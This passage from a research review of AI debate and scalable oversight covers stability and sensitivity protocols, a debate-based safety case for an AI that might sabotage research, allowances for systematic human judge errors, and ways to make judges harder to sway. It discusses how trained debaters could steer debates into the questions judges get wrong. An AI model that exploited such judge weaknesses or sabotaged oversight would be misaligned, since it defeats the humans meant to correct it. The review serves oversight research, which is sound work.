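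This protection works only if honest provers can avoid arguments that depend on very small changes in those probabilities, a requirement called stability. The protocol rejects unstable arguments even when they are correct, and its guarantee holds only on average over many questions. In July 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues corrected an error in their main theorem. They leave systematic human mistakes to future work. AISI lists a trial of the protocol with human participants among its open problems.

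*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol that lets the opponent object that an argument is too fragile. Suppose a claim counts as true if most of 99 published papers support it. An AI says 66 do, when no more than 49 do. At least 17 of the 66 must then be false examples, so an opponent who checks one at random has about a one-in-four chance of exposing the lie. If the AI had said 50 papers support the claim, a single false example could be enough to overturn it, and the opponent might have to check all 50 to find it. Under the new protocol, the opponent can win by pointing out this fragility.

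The saving in judgments grows with each level of argument. If every paper's correctness depended on 99 further claims, and each of those on 99 more, checking everything would take 970,299 judgments. An opponent with a one-in-four chance of success at each of the three levels would expose a lie in one debate out of 64, and repeating the debate about 290 times would expose it with 99% probability. The guarantee now holds for each question, but Li and colleagues still treat human judgment as an oracle.

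An argument that would still hold if a few of its parts were false may also hold if a few verdicts are wrong. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) uses this idea to verify the work of a single AI without an opponent. If the result would stay the same even with a small share of wrong human answers, a person can check a sample of the answers instead of all of them. The paper suggests making tasks robust by rephrasing questions or taking the majority answer of several people. This helps against careless mistakes, but if most of those people share a weakness, they will outvote the rest.

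### Allowing for errors in unknown places

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines one for an AI that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it. Training by debate is supposed to make the AI honest enough that its remaining errors can't add up to serious harm. The argument allows for random mistakes by judges, which should cancel out during training, but it requires a limit on their systematic mistakes. Because the training would use models that imitate human judges, the argument also requires a limit on the models' mistakes in imitating them.

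Buhl and colleagues suggest gathering evidence from trial debates and from comparisons with known answers in fields such as maths. They acknowledge that good judgment there may not carry over to questions whose answers can't be checked, that judges may have unknown biases, and that nobody knows how low the error has to be. They expect good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the case to secure, and don't think the argument as a whole is strong with current techniques.

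UK AISI's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025) proposes a weaker assumption, that judges may be wrong on some small fraction of questions, without anyone having to know which ones. The AI attacking a claim may overrule the judges on any questions it chooses, up to that fraction. The defender wins only if its argument still holds. In a discussion of its research plans, UK AISI adds that the protocol could report uncertainty when that many errors might change the answer.

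For example, suppose a claim stands if at least five of nine smaller questions get a yes, and the judges may be wrong on any two of them. If they say yes to seven, the attacker can overturn two and five are left, so the claim stands. If they say yes to six, only four are left, and the protocol should report the result as undetermined. The judges' majority verdict would be the same in both cases.

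A real allowance would apply to a very large pool of questions, and the choice of pool matters. Judges might be wrong on only 1% of the questions that people normally answer, but trained debaters could steer almost every debate into that 1%. If researchers instead use the questions that trained debaters actually raise, they know what the questions are but still have to assume how often judges get them wrong. A commenter on the post also pointed out that even a tiny fraction of a huge pool could include every question that bears on a given claim. The attacker could then overrule all of them, and the defender could hardly ever win.

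Choosing the fraction is also difficult. One suggestion in the discussion of UK AISI's post is to have larger teams of experts spend more time on some questions and see how often ordinary judges were wrong. Another is to raise the fraution until the protocol stops being useful and then lower it a little, but that bases the fraction on how much error the protocol can tolerate, not on how often judges err. After the COVID-19 debates, human judges were still wrong about 30% of the time, and few arguments could survive an allowance for that much error. People might do much better on the narrower questions they would get under these protocols, but researchers would have to measure this.

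### Measures for human judges

Developers can also try to make judges yield less. Most of the available measures come from psychology experiments, which tested them for other purposes.

| Measure | What researchers have tested | What is still only proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Recording the judge's answer beforehand | People judging lines in a group | Using it to protect judges from an AI's arguments |
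| Private verdicts | People judging lines in a group | Using them on panels that oversee AI |
| Independent votes before discussion | People who had read AI debates, without a comparison group that skipped the first vote | Using the votes as a training signal |
| Length limits | An AI judge during training, and people in conversations about policy | Limits for human judges in debate training |
| Delayed verdicts | How far persuasion fades over weeks | Making judges wait before they decide |
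| Questions with known answers | Measuring judges in experiments, and teaching people which adviser to trust | Routine checks during training |
| Swapping sides | Persuasion experiments with human listeners | Routine checks on judges |
| Control arguments with no content | Persuasion experiments with human listeners | Routine checks on judges |

Recording the first answer takes a judge only a moment, and it lets the developer count wrong answers corrected separately from right answers abandoned. It made Deutsch and Gerard's participants much less likely to go along with a group, but it could also make a judge stick to a wrong answer. It doesn't give much protection by itself, since participants in the main study by Recchia and colleagues gave a first estimate and still became more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers.

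Private verdicts don't help the many raters who already work alone, and judges who never have to defend a verdict may take less care over it. Independent votes require several judges for each question. A developer who bans discussion also loses the cases in which one person can show the others why an answer is right, as happened with the Linda puzzle. It would be better to allow discussion and keep the votes from before and after it. Length limits remove evidence as well as padding, both for the critic in the maths study and for the AI in the policy conversations.

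A judge who decides the next day is no longer tired, but may have forgotten the good reasons as well as the pressure. Much of a persuasive conversation's effect can also last for weeks, so a short delay might remove little of it. AISI asks whether more time to reflect would help overall, since waiting leaves developers with fewer verdicts. It cites research suggesting that people should decide quickly on very easy and very hard questions, and take longer on those in between.

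Questions with known answers are the most useful check, because they let developers measure the two acceptance rates assumed in the worked example. However, this takes a lot of time. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a judge accepts 80% of correct arguments and 60% of wrong ones, a developer needs about 80 arguments of each kind. At 20 minutes per argument, that is more than 50 hours for each judge, so developers would probably have to pool results across judges and might miss the individuals who yield most. The results may also go out of date, because any advantage judges have from knowing things the models don't shrinks as models improve. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed earlier studies in which simple oversight methods seemed to work, and concluded that this advantage had probably helped the human evaluators.

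Having the model argue each side of a question in turn would show whether it can win from either side. This takes twice as many judges, because hearing the first case would influence how a judge sees the second. The test can also overstate how well judges detect false answers if the model argues for those answers less effectively than a model that had learned to win.

A judge who accepts control arguments as often as real ones isn't using the evidence. Judges can still be right to accept some controls, because a bare answer from a model that is usually right is some reason to believe it. The developer therefore has to compare the two acceptance rates and can't expect the rate for controls to be zero. Judges who discover that some arguments are controls may start to distrust every argument they read.

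If a developer penalises judges only for accepting bad arguments, their safest policy is to accept almost nothing. Suppose a strict judge accepts 8% of correct arguments and 2% of wrong ones. Each acceptance has a likelihood ratio of 4, three times as high as in the original example, but a correct argument earns only 0.06 points more than a wrong one on average, compared with 0.2 before. Detecting that difference would take about 200 verdicts of each kind, rather than about 80, and a judge who accepted nothing would give the model nothing to learn from. Language models trained only to resist pressure often became worse at accepting corrections, and the same might happen to people. The checks therefore need to include sound arguments for answers that the judge at first rejected, and the penalty for rejecting one must be as large as the penalty for accepting an empty argument.
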